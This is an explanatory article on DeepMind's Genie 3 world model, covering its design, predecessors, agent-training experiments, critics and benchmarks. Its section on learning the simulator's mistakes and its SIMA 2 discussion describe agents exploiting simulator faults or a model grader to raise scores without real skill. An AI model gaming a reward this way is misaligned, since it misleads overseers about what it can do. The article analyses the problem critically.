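# Google DeepMind's Genie 3: a real-time world model and the claim that it is a step toward AGI

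## What Genie 3 is and what DeepMind's demonstrations showed

Genie 3 is an AI model that turns a written description into an environment that a person or another AI system can move through as the model generates it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced it on 5 August 2025. The project's two leads, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), called models of this kind "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" in *Genie 3*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks, though definitions differ. At first, only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. Google opened it to subscribers in January 2026 through a web prototype called Project Genie, and its successor, Genie 4, followed in late October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

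Genie 3 is a world model, an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions taken in it. A world model has to predict what a viewer would see after turning left or right, whereas an ordinary video generator only produces a clip to watch.

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, put this in exact terms. An environment has hidden states, observations of those states, a set of actions, and a rule for how actions change the state. The simulator never sees the hidden state. It learns only the distribution

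$$q(o_n \mid o_{<n}, a_{\le n})$$

which is the probability of the next observation $o_n$, given every earlier observation and every action up to the latest one. In the 1993 shooting game Doom, the hidden state is the contents of the program's memory, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the actions are key presses. A simulator of this kind has no ammunition counter and no list of where the monsters are. It has to recover all of that from past pictures and key presses, so a great deal depends on how many past pictures it can use.

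### The models before it

Neural simulations of games predate the Genie series. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a Doom environment, then trained a second network to play inside the imitation. Training such simulations generally required recordings that paired each frame with the button the player pressed, and internet videos don't include that information.

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, found a way to learn the controls from video alone. They trained the first Genie on 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games. The model has three components. A video tokenizer compresses each frame into a set of discrete codes. A dynamics model predicts the next frame's codes from the codes of past frames and an action. A latent action model supplies the actions, which are missing from the footage. During training, its encoder receives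 the frames so far and the next frame, and represents the change between them as one of only eight codes. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Because one of eight codes can't hold a whole picture, the reconstruction is best when the code captures what the past frames don't already predict, which in a platform game is largely what the player did.

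For play, the researchers discarded the latent action model except for its list of eight codes, and the player chose a code by number. Nobody had labelled the numbers, but each did much the same thing from one scene to the next, and Bruce and colleagues compared finding out what they did to learning the buttons on a new controller. Genie was still hardly playable, because it ran at about one frame per second and could draw on only 16 past frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at the frame rate of its training footage.

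Valevski and colleagues designed GameNGen for speed, and it imitated a single game, Doom, at 20 frames per second on one of Google's AI chips. They trained an automated player and recorded its games. Then they adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, to predict the next frame from the previous 64 frames and actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) places GameNGen after GameGAN, which imitated Doom and Pac-Man with a less stable training method, and DIAMOND, which used diffusion to imitate Atari games.

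GameNGen's weak point was its history of little more than three seconds. Much of the game's state lasted longer because it was visible in every frame, as the health and ammunition figures were. When the screen did not show what had happened earlier, the model relied on patterns in its training data. A player who kept firing at nothing might make an enemy appear, because the automated player in that data had usually fired when enemies were present. A longer history did not help much. Going from one past frame to four raised a measure of pixel-level similarity from 20.94 to 22.26 decibels, but going from four to 64 added only 0.10. Valevski and colleagues concluded that a longer memory would probably need a different architecture or training scheme.

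*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 December 2024, showed three-dimensional worlds that began from a single image and responded to keyboard and mouse. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds. Those examples came from the full model, and only a faster version with lower picture quality could run in real time. DeepMind also published a few outtakes, including one in which a ghost appears in a garden without any user input and another in which a snowboarder starts doing parkour.

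Jack Parker-Holder later told a16z speedrun, in *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, that Genie 2's worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. After Genie 2, his team began working with Shlomi Fruchter, who had worked on GameNGen and co-led Google's video generator Veo 2. Their collaboration produced Genie 3, which, judging by its announced figures, seems to be an attempt to combine the strengths of both lines of work.

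| Model | What it generates | Resolution | Speed | Usable history | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | 2D game scenes from an image | 160 × 90 in training | About 1 frame per second | 16 frames | No figure given |
| GameNGen (August 2024) | Doom only | 320 × 240 | 20 frames per second | 64 frames, just over 3 seconds | Several minutes |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 3D worlds from an image | 360p | Real time only at reduced quality | Some recall of scenery out of view | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds |
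| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 3D worlds from text | 720p | 24 frames per second | About 1 minute | A few minutes |

The last two columns measure different things. Interaction duration is how long someone can explore a world before it degrades or the session ends, which DeepMind put at a few minutes. Visual memory is how far back the model can recall what it has shown, which DeepMind put at up to about one minute. A tree that leaves the view for 40 seconds should look the same when it returns, but DeepMind made no such claim for a tree that has been out of view for three minutes, even if the session is still running. Several reporters confused the two measures. Both heise online's *Genie 3* and TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) reported that the model had a memory of several minutes.

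### How Genie 3 generates a world

A session starts with a text prompt describing a setting, from which the model generates an opening view. The user presses keys to walk forward or turn. After each key press, the model generates the next frame based on the prompt, the key press and the frames it has already produced. This process is called autoregressive generation because each new frame is conditioned on those before it. Fruchter told TechCrunch that looking back at earlier frames is "a key part of the architecture", in an interview that bdtechtube's *DeepMind thinks its new Genie 3 world model presents a stepping stone* (2025) reproduces in full.

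At 24 frames per second, Genie 3 has an average of about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame, slightly less than the 50 milliseconds GameNGen took. One minute of history contains 1,440 frames at 720p (1280 by 720 pixels), or about 1.33 billion pixels. That is 270 times as many as the 4.9 million pixels in GameNGen's history of 64 smaller frames.

Compression reduces the problem but does not solve it. GameNGen's encoder reduced each patch of 8 by 8 pixels to four numbers. DeepMind has not disclosed whether Genie 3 uses patches of the same size, but if it does, one minute of video would still contain about 20.7 million of them. Bruce and colleagues had already found video of about ten thousand tokens difficult to handle with a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because the memory it needs grows with the square of the video's length. Genie 3 must condense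 its history or select the part relevant to the current view. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explained that when a user returns to a spot last seen a minute earlier, the model has to find what it showed there, and that it must do such look-ups several times per second, but they did not describe how it does this.

DeepMind has published almost nothing else about how the model works internally. The presenter of the video channel AI Explained, who attended the press briefing, delayed the video *Genie 3* hoping for a paper, then reported that there was none. The abstract of a later conference talk, NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, repeats the headline figures without technical detail. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, gives a looser frame rate of 20–24 per second and also omits the architecture. None of these sources gives the number of parameters, the training data, the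 compression method or the hardware that one session needs. In Genie 2, which DeepMind did describe briefly, an autoencoder compressed the frames and a large transformer predicted the next compressed frame by diffusion. Genie 3 may well follow the same outline, but nobody outside Google can confirm it.

A known weakness of the frame-by-frame method is that the model's output becomes its input. If a door comes out slightly crooked in frame 100, frame 101 builds on the crooked door, frame 102 builds on frame 101, and the scene gradually drifts away from anything in the training data.

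GameNGen provides the clearest measurements of the effect. Valevski and colleagues trained it on histories of real Doom frames, a standard practice called teacher forcing. In use, the model had to work from its own imperfect frames. Even with the player standing still, image quality deteriorated badly after 20 to 30 frames, or little more than a second of play. They fixed this by adding random noise to the history during training, which taught the network to correct flawed frames. GameNGen then stayed stable for many minutes. DeepMind has also not disclosed whether Genie 3 uses this method.

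A generator that makes a whole clip at once avoids much of this trouble because it can adjust the first and last frames together until they agree. An interactive model cannot do this, because the user's actions arrive during the session and it cannot revise frames the user has already seen. This is why Parker-Holder and Fruchter called autoregressive generation of an environment the harder technical problem. The difference also gives context for Genie 3's 720p resolution. Heise online pointed out that Veo, which takes no input while it runs, can produce video at up to 4K.

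Software usually keeps a virtual place looking the same by storing it. Neural radiance fields (NeRFs), introduced in 2020, use a network trained on photographs of a scene to give the colour and density of any point in it. Gaussian splatting, from 2023, stores the scene as many small coloured blobs, each with a position and a shape. Both methods compute each view from the stored scene, so a wall behind the camera stays the same while it is out of view. DeepMind says the drawback is that somebody has to provide the explicit 3D representation, whereas Genie 3's worlds, generated frame by frame, are "far more dynamic and rich".

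Genie 3 keeps no such stored scene, and DeepMind called its consistency "an emergent capability", meaning, according to TechCrunch's report, that the researchers did not explicitly program it. The claim covers only how the network uses earlier frames, since by Fruchter's description access to them was a deliberate part of the design. If DeepMind is right, the network learned to use those frames to redraw the same trees in the same places without a map of where the trees are. Without a paper, outsiders cannot tell how far the training data or the training objective pushed it in that direction. A stored scene guarantees that a wall will still be there, but the learned behavior only makes this likely, and how likely would have to be measured.

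### Promptable world events and the stated limitations

Besides moving around, a user can change the world while it is running by typing an instruction. DeepMind calls these changes, which can include new weather, objects or characters, promptable world events. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* described a demonstration at the press briefing in which the model added a herd of deer to a mountain slope as someone skied down it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter saw a research use for these events, which create "what if" situations that could help an AI agent learn to cope with the unexpected.

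Such an event is not something the agent does. The text comes from outside and edits the world around whoever is in it. The skier can steer, but only the person at the keyboard can summon deer. When DeepMind tried Genie 3 with SIMA, its agent for following instructions in 3D virtual worlds, the agent sent only navigation actions. A long list of possible events therefore says little about how much an agent can do for itself, and DeepMind put this first among the five limitations that it listed:

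- Agents can directly perform only a constrained range of actions.
- Accurate modelling of complex interactions between several independent agents in a shared environment remains an open research problem.
- The model cannot reproduce real-world locations with perfect geographic accuracy.
- Clear, legible text often appears only when the prompt supplies the words.
- A session supports a few minutes of continuous interaction, not hours.

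The list omits physical accuracy, although people who watched the demonstrations found fault with it. Engadget's reporter thought the deer moved unrealistically, TechCrunch's reporter noticed that the snow did not move as it should around the skier, and TechTalks mentioned people who appeared to walk backward. When the presenter of AI Explained raised physics errors at the briefing, both leads agreed that they were a real issue. Parker-Holder also told a16z speedrun that more dynamic scenes tended to work less well, with weaker motion. By the time subscribers got access, Google had added the limitation itself, warning in *Project Genie* that generated worlds might not always follow real-world physics. Several of the original five limitations have persisted beyond Genie 3, since Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still names text, real locations and interactions between agents as weaknesses.

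### What the recordings can establish

DeepMind's evidence in August 2025 consisted of recordings, which it described as captures of real-time interaction. They showed natural landscapes, animals, animated fiction and historical places. Two of them test memory. In one, the camera moves around a ruined Greek temple, and the trees to the left of the building look the same at 0, 20 and 40 seconds although they pass in and out of view. In the other, a character paints on a wall, looks away and looks back, and the paint is still there. The wall is the more demanding test. A model could redraw plausible trees from general knowledge of such places, but the marks on the wall existed only because of what the user had just done.

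Recordings like these can show that a capability exists. If the paint is still there even once, the model can preserve a user's changes while they are out of view, which GameNGen, with its three seconds of history, would have struggled to do. The recordings also show the frame rate and resolution, but not how often the paint stays. A model that kept it in one session out of 20 could produce the same clip as a model that kept it in 19, if someone chose which clip to publish. DeepMind did not say how many attempts it made for any of its recordings.

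Google researchers had published more evidence for an earlier model, GameNGen, than was given for Genie 3. Valevski and colleagues showed ten people 130 short random clips of GameNGen beside the real game, and the raters picked out the real one 58 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In a further 150 comparisons, they used clips taken after five to ten minutes of play to test whether accumulated errors made the simulation recognisable, and the raters did no better than chance. The researchers said they could often spot the real game within seconds because they knew what to look for. The test measured how often people could tell the simulation from the game, though its clips lasted about three seconds at most, which favours a model with a short memory.

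The visible mistakes in the Genie 3 demonstrations are in one respect better evidence than the successes, because DeepMind chose the material to present the model well. The snow and the deer are therefore unlikely to be worse than the model's typical output. They suggest that physical errors were common enough to appear even in a favourable selection, but they don't show how common. Measuring a failure rate would require running several sessions for each of a fixed set of prompts and counting how many went wrong. DeepMind released no such count with Genie 3.

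## The argument that world models lead to AGI, and the experiments with agents

DeepMind's claim about AGI depends much more on what AI agents can learn in Genie 3's worlds than on how those worlds look to people. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models a stepping stone because developers can use them to give agents "an unlimited curriculum" of simulated places to train in. Laid out step by step, the argument has four premises:

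1. An agent becomes general by practising in many different environments.
2. Hand-built simulators and real-world data cannot supply enough of that practice.
3. A world model can supply it, because it generates new environments on request, including "what if" cases that seldom occur.
4. Skills that an agent learns in generated environments also work outside them, and eventually in the physical world.

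The argument is older than Genie 3. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that in 2022 his team was training agents in simulations by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, but lacked "sufficiently rich and diverse environments to get the level of generality required for AGI". Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who later worked on SIMA 2, had already suggested in 2019 that a neural network could serve as a universal world model, able to produce any type of environment for an agent to learn in.

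Neither of Genie 3's leads defined AGI in the announcement. In his remark, Parker-Holder treats it as a degree of generality in an agent. Fruchter said that Genie 3's real value would be in training agents for general-purpose tasks, which he considered essential to reaching AGI, according to a TechCrunch extract republished by Human Progress. On its product page for Genie 3, Google DeepMind linked AGI to agents capable of "reasoning, problem solving, and real-world actions". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has set a stricter standard in interviews, describing AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have. A robot that could tidy any kitchen would be very general by Parker-Holder's standard, but it would not meet Hassabis's if it could not also do original physics.

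"Stepping stone" is ambiguous too. It could mean that nobody will reach AGI without world models, or only that world models will help.

### SIMA in Genie 3's worlds

For the August 2025 announcement, DeepMind generated worlds for a recent version of its SIMA agent and gave the agent a set of goals in each. SIMA sent navigation actions, and Genie 3 generated what happened next. The researchers did not give Genie 3 the goals. If they had, it might have generated a red door right in front of an agent that was looking for one.

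Parker-Holder and Fruchter described the agent experiment as a test of whether Genie 3's worlds were compatible with future agent training. An agent acted in a generated world, but they reported no training there and no success rates. SIMA had already solved simple tasks in Genie 2's game-like worlds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter identified Genie 3's consistency as the advance, because it let the agent carry out longer sequences of actions.

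SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, went further and trained an agent inside Genie 3. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models. It receives the picture on the screen but has no access to the game's internal state, and it produces text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The team trained it first on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. This initial training used seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments, but no Genie worlds.

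The results give mixed support to the premise that varied practice makes an agent general. Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of the tasks in these ten environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent. Skill with text and images alone evidently did not make models good at acting, at least in 2025.

SIMA 2 also did much better than its predecessor in games that neither had trained on. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 managed two and SIMA 2 managed 26. But the team had added only one training environment since SIMA 1, the game Space Engineers. The biggest change was the Gemini model at the agent's core, and the team credited Gemini's general knowledge for much of SIMA 2's ability in Minecraft. Most of the new generality probably came from Gemini's earlier training on text, images and video, although the team had also changed the agent's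 training data and methods.

The team then placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, both urban and natural. The agent could navigate to particular points of interest in a wide range of them, but the team judged this from examples and gave no success rate. This is a kind of transfer, in which a skill learned in hand-built games works in generated worlds, but DeepMind's argument requires skills to transfer in the opposite direction.

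#### Learning inside a generated world

The team's next experiment came closest to testing the argument. They divided their Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. The tasks were mainly navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks, and a separate Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts, without any human demonstrations of the tasks.

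SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the natural tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, although it had not trained in those worlds. The team called this a preliminary example of an agent learning within a universal world model. It is the best published evidence that Genie 3 can be used to train agents.

It is harder to say how much the agent improved. A score of 50 counted as success, so a gain of 25 points could turn failure into success or leave the agent still failing. The scores also came from Gemini. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, but reported no human ratings for the Genie 3 tasks. An agent trained on a model's scores can learn to raise those scores without improving as much at the task.

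The team had a better check in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen in its initial training. After practising there on tasks that Gemini set and scored, the agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 when a person gave it instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour. The game's own rules determined whether it had built one. ASKA is an ordinary commercial game, so this way of training an agent does not need a world model. Genie 3 would supply new places to practise.

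Genie 3 also generated the natural worlds, so they did not test the agent outside the simulator. If Genie 3 let characters walk through hedges, an agent that learned that shortcut in a city park could score better in a forest too, but would get stuck at a real hedge. A stronger test would train the agent in Genie 3 and measure it in a conventional game or on a robot. The SIMA team mentioned robots only as a possible future step.

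### Driving and robotics

Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google DeepMind, built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3 and announced it on 6 February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The scarcity premise also applies to driving, because most driving simulators are trained only on what a company's own cars have recorded. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that such simulators are "constrained by the on-road data they collect".

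Genie 3 had learned from a much wider range of video. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar data, which are the distance measurements its cars make with laser pulses. Waymo's engineers can control the simulated car's driving, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe a scene in words. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and a lion.

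The engineers can also use a recorded drive to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. Simulations reconstructed with Gaussian splatting break down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured what the car would now see. Waymo's model generates the missing views. This strongly supports the premise that a world model can supply rare and "what if" cases.

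Waymo's system acts in these worlds, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) described their purpose as training it on unusual situations. Waymo gave no figures for whether the training improves driving on real roads, or for how closely the simulated sensor data matches real data. Engineers could measure the match on an ordinary street by driving down it, but they can hardly do so for a tornado, so the simulator's accuracy is hardest to check for the rare events it is most useful for. Even if the training does improve driving, that would not make the system a general agent.

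Google DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4, presented in October 2026, is weaker evidence. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google language model, writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the scene. DeepMind said this opened up "an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but it published no success rates and reported no test on a physical robot.

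Unlike in the SIMA test, the generator here receives the plan. If a caption describes a gripper lifting a cup, Genie 4 can draw a successful lift even if a real gripper would have dropped the cup. One of DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 asks for a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". A model that draws the sparks is following the prompt, but a robot should not learn laboratory work from it. The experiment shows a planner directing a simulation, which is only loosely a case of acting in a world, and it does not show learning or transfer.

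Transferring a learned skill is difficult even without a simulator. Google DeepMind (2026) described moving a skill from one robot body to another as "incredibly difficult" when it introduced its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. A skill learned in a Genie world would have to carry over between more different settings, from pressing keys in a generated picture to controlling a robot's motors and dealing with friction and weight.

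### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent that learns by trial and error will use anything that earns a reward, including faults in the simulator. In GameNGen, firing at nothing could make an enemy appear, so an agent rewarded for killing enemies could learn to shoot at empty walls.

Ha and Schmidhuber measured the problem in 2018 with their own imitation of Doom, in which the agent had to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. Some agents found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the least random version of the imitation, agents survived for an average of 2,086 time steps, but they lasted only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The researchers then made the imitation more random, which made its faults harder to exploit reliably. In the best version, the agent averaged 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the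 real game.

So skills learned in a simulator of this kind can transfer, but a high score inside it is weak evidence that they have. DeepMind has not published a comparable pair of numbers for Genie 3. The remedy may also be harder to apply to Genie 3, since Ha and Schmidhuber could check every adjustment against the real Doom, and most of Genie 3's worlds have no original to check against. Starting from real footage helps. Waymo can convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its car's sensors would have detected, and considers this its most realistic and factual method. But relying on footage gives up some of the unlimited variety that made a world model attractive.

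The narrow range of actions is another obstacle, because an agent that can only walk up to a mushroom won't learn to pick it. Waymo's version shows that developers can add the controls for a particular job through further training. But driving needs few controls, while a robot hand has many joints and depends on forces that a picture shows only indirectly.

### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

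Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with DeepMind that AI needs world models. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMI raised $1 billion in initial funding. LeCun thinks large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. In a 2022 paper he argued that a system needs to foresee the consequences of its actions before it can reason and plan in the physical world.

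His quarrel with models like Genie 3 is over what they predict. At a computer vision conference in 2026 he dismissed pixel prediction as a false problem, according to the headline of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). When a car drives past a tree, a model that predicts pixels has to draw the leaves, although no leaf affects how the car should steer. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the next observation. In a simple form, training minimises

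$$\lVert g(f(o_t), a_t) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ summarizes an observation $o_t$ as a list of numbers, and $g$ predicts the next list from the current one and the action $a_t$. The summary can leave out details that are impossible to predict. But if $f$ gave the same numbers for every observation, the prediction error would be zero and the model would be useless, so designers add a rule that keeps the summaries varied.

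*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) used such a rule and trained the summaries, the prediction of their changes and the choice of actions together. To plan, the model samples possible actions and predicts where each would lead, without generating images. It succeeded on 89.7 per cent of tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs. On long tasks it reached 46.2 per cent, up from 10.9, and it planned 32.3 times faster. It was also competitive with established methods at imitating demonstrations, including on physical robots. The gains are impressive, but the planning comparisons are with other JEPAs, so they do not show whether abstract prediction works better than a generator like Genie 3.

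A JEPA works inside an agent and helps it choose what to do, while Genie 3 generates the surroundings in which an agent practises, so an agent could plan with a JEPA and still train in a Genie world. Those surroundings have to include pictures for SIMA 2, which takes them as input, and camera and lidar data for Waymo's cars. LeCun's objection is therefore stronger against treating realistic pictures as a sign of understanding than against using them for practice.

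Several critics have attacked that first idea. In *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* (2026), an opinion article for TechRadar, Eric Hal Schwartz objected that creating convincing fake worlds does not mean that AI understands the real one. This is true, but DeepMind's argument requires an agent to learn something useful in the simulator, whether or not the simulator understands anything. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reported a more basic doubt from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that "world model" had become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

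### Necessary or only useful

By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers have not described any role for generated 3D worlds in this progress. That makes it hard to argue that every important part of general intelligence depends on such worlds.

The premise about varied practice is easier to defend. Proof checkers and software tests are also training environments, since each takes an attempt and reports whether it succeeded. These environments are exact and easy to run, but household work and driving have no equivalent, so the shortage that Parker-Holder described is real in those areas. Whether AGI requires solving it depends on how AGI is defined. If Hassabis's list of cognitive capabilities includes spatial ones, an AI that could do all of a mathematician's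 work but couldn't find its way around a building would fail his test.

SIMA 2's results provide little evidence that practice in virtual worlds improves reasoning in general. After its full training, the agent scored 15.4 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics problems, 19.5 per cent lower on difficult science questions and 8.4 per cent lower on a coding test. The SIMA team, which had aimed to preserve these abilities while adding new ones, regarded the losses as modest.

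AI systems that write good code could also ease the shortage of environments by writing simulators. The SIMA team cited one such project, *OMNI-EPIC*, in which language models program new environments for agents to learn in. A programmed world is usually less realistic than one generated by Genie 3, but its objects stay where the agent left them, and the program can check exactly whether the agent succeeded.

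## What testers and subscribers found, and how access and safeguards developed

For nearly six months after the August 2025 announcement, outsiders could use Genie 3 only if DeepMind invited them. It invited what it called "a small cohort of academics and creators", two of whom published accounts of what they had tried.

Julian Togelius, who researches AI and games at New York University, tested Genie 3 and considered it by far the most advanced model of its kind (Togelius, 2025, *Genie 3 and the future of neural game engines*). He could move, turn the camera and use a "jump" action whose effect varied between worlds. His sessions lasted one minute each, and his hosts told him that worlds typically stayed playable for a few minutes before they degraded.

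Familiar scenarios worked best. He could race a Ferrari through Greenwich Village, but he thought nobody would play such a game if they could play a good one. Stranger requests, such as a photorealistic Tetris, gave him more ideas, though graphical errors became more common as the requests got stranger. Small changes to a prompt often didn't have the effect he expected.

He therefore doubted that such models would replace game engines, the software studios use to build games. In an engine, a designer can move one wall without changing anything else. Weak control is also a problem for training agents. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent has learned to open doors in general, or only one particular door, needs to change the door and keep the rest of the room the same. Togelius was more hopeful that developers could adapt a model to one game and shrink it into a fast, low-resolution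 version, where agents could plan and learn more quickly than in an ordinary engine.

Tejas Kulkarni, an AI researcher, spent a day with Genie 3 and described it in a post that the mirror site bird.makeup reproduces. Its visual memory impressed him because objects stayed roughly the same after being hidden from view. Drone shots, lighting and stylised worlds with a walking character also worked well. But Genie 3 failed on towers of blocks, a classic psychological test of intuitive physics. One-on-one combat did not work, nor did simple game logic such as collecting a key, walking to a door and unlocking it.

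The key-and-door failure is especially informative because many household tasks depend on keeping track of things that are out of sight. Genie 3 has to rely on earlier frames, and the screen may show no sign of the key once it is in the player's pocket. A model can be good at redrawing trees and still lose track of whether the player has the key.

DeepMind invited both men, Togelius described his hosts as friends, and Google DeepMind later listed Kulkarni among the core contributors to Genie 4. These ties are a reason to discount their praise somewhat, but they hardly weaken the lists of failures, which neither man had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

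### Project Genie

On 29 January 2026, Google opened Project Genie to adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. The plan cost $250 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*. A subscriber describes an environment and a character, and an image generator called Nano Banana Pro draws a preview that the subscriber can edit. Genie 3 then turns the picture into a world, which lasted 60 seconds at launch. Google left out promptable world events, so subscribers could not test one of the main features DeepMind had demonstrated.

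For The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, Peters (2026) tried a world much like DeepMind's recording of the painted wall. The player rolls a ball that leaves a trail of paint in the snow. Peters sometimes found streaks missing where he had already rolled, although the whole session fit within the minute of visual memory that DeepMind had claimed. In another world, part of a racetrack turned into grass. He did not count these lapses, so his account doesn't establish a failure rate, but he felt that he could not trust the worlds to stay consistent.

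The controls also responded so slowly that Peters found his game-like worlds basically unplayable. He suspected his Wi-Fi, but Togelius had noticed a lag too, and Google's *Get started with Project Genie* lists the delay as a known issue. The page also says that characters may run backwards and that the picture sometimes darkens over time. The darkening may come from errors accumulating from frame to frame.

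Google advises users who cannot control a character in a realistic scene to make the scene more like a game. If control is weaker in realistic worlds, training in them may transfer less well to robots, since those worlds most resemble the places where robots would work. Users also cannot return to a world once the timer ends. Generating it again from the same prompts may give a different result, so a researcher could not be sure of putting two agents in exactly the same world.

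In May 2026 Google extended Project Genie to AI Ultra subscribers in other countries and let them start from a location in Google Maps Street View, though only from locations in the United States.

### What the benchmarks measured

Wider access also let outsiders compare Genie 3 with its competitors. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 158 cases, each with a starting scene and a fixed sequence of movement commands. The researchers, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, had to operate Genie 3 through an automated web browser because Google offered no public programming interface for it. To score navigation, they estimated the camera's path from the finished video and compared it with the path the commands should have produced. They used AI models to judge the physics in the videos.

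The following scores, out of 100, compare Genie 3 with the group of six models, itself included, that take key presses or similar commands.

| Dimension | Genie 3 | Group average | Best in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 75.2 | 75.3 | Happy Oyster, 77.3 |
| Match with the described setting | 72.5 | 68.9 | Happy Oyster, 74.2 |
| Navigation | 73.3 | 77.7 | Happy Oyster, 85.1 |
| Consistency | 82.6 | 76.5 | Happy Oyster, 84.3 |
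| Physics | 65.7 | 61.7 | Genie 3, 65.7 |

Genie 3 ranked first in this group on physics but fifth of six on navigation. An agent that presses "left" and sees the world move another way gets misleading feedback, so this weakness matters more for training than a slightly blurred picture would.

Genie 3 ranked tenth of 20 models on physics. Six of the nine models ahead of it were video generators that take text instructions. Physics scores correlated strongly with video quality (0.84) but barely with navigation (−0.15). Ying and colleagues inferred that physical plausibility comes from broad training on video, not from training in control. If they are right, making a video model controllable does not by itself make its output more physically plausible.

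*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested world models using more than 1,000 cases and sessions of 10 to 60 seconds. In first-person views, Genie 3 came first overall and first on physics (66.67) and memory (72.09), but eighth at following commands and ninth on visual quality. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the competing model Happy Oyster, so Genie 3's first place is more credible. In third-person views, Happy Oyster narrowly beat Genie 3 on physics, 68.90 to 67.15.

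The memory test sends the camera out and back again. Software builds one cloud of 3D points from the outward journey and another from the return, then calculates two ratios:

$$S_{\text{ret}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\delta_{\text{out}\to\text{back}}}\right), \qquad S_{\text{anti}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\sigma_{\text{back}}}{\delta_{\text{back}\to\text{out}}}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the average distance from a point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. The quantity $\sigma$ is the same distance between two random halves of a single cloud, so it measures how coarse the reconstruction is. The first ratio falls when something has disappeared by the return journey, and the second falls when something new has appeared. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two ratios, which is high only if both are high.

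If both ratios were 0.72, a score of 72.09 would mean that the mismatch between the journeys was about 1.4 times the coarseness of the reconstruction, which is quite good. The score is therefore not the percentage of a scene that Genie 3 remembered. The test compares shapes, and a streak of paint on flat snow has almost no shape, so a model could score well and still lose the trail that Peters had painted.

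In October 2026, *WMEval* (2026) set a harder test by comparing six interactive world models with physical simulations. Project Genie got the full chain of cause and effect right in 3 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent, but even 48 per cent would be poor for a place where agents are supposed to learn what their actions do. The result fits Kulkarni's trouble with block towers. Genie 3 seems better suited to teaching agents to navigate, which is mostly what SIMA 2 practised in it, than to teaching them to handle objects.

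### What Genie 4 added

Google DeepMind gave Genie 4 to trusted testers on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on 18 November that eligible AI Ultra subscribers could use it and that people on the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list. Users can type changes to a world while it is running, and the model generates sound with the picture, including characters' speech.

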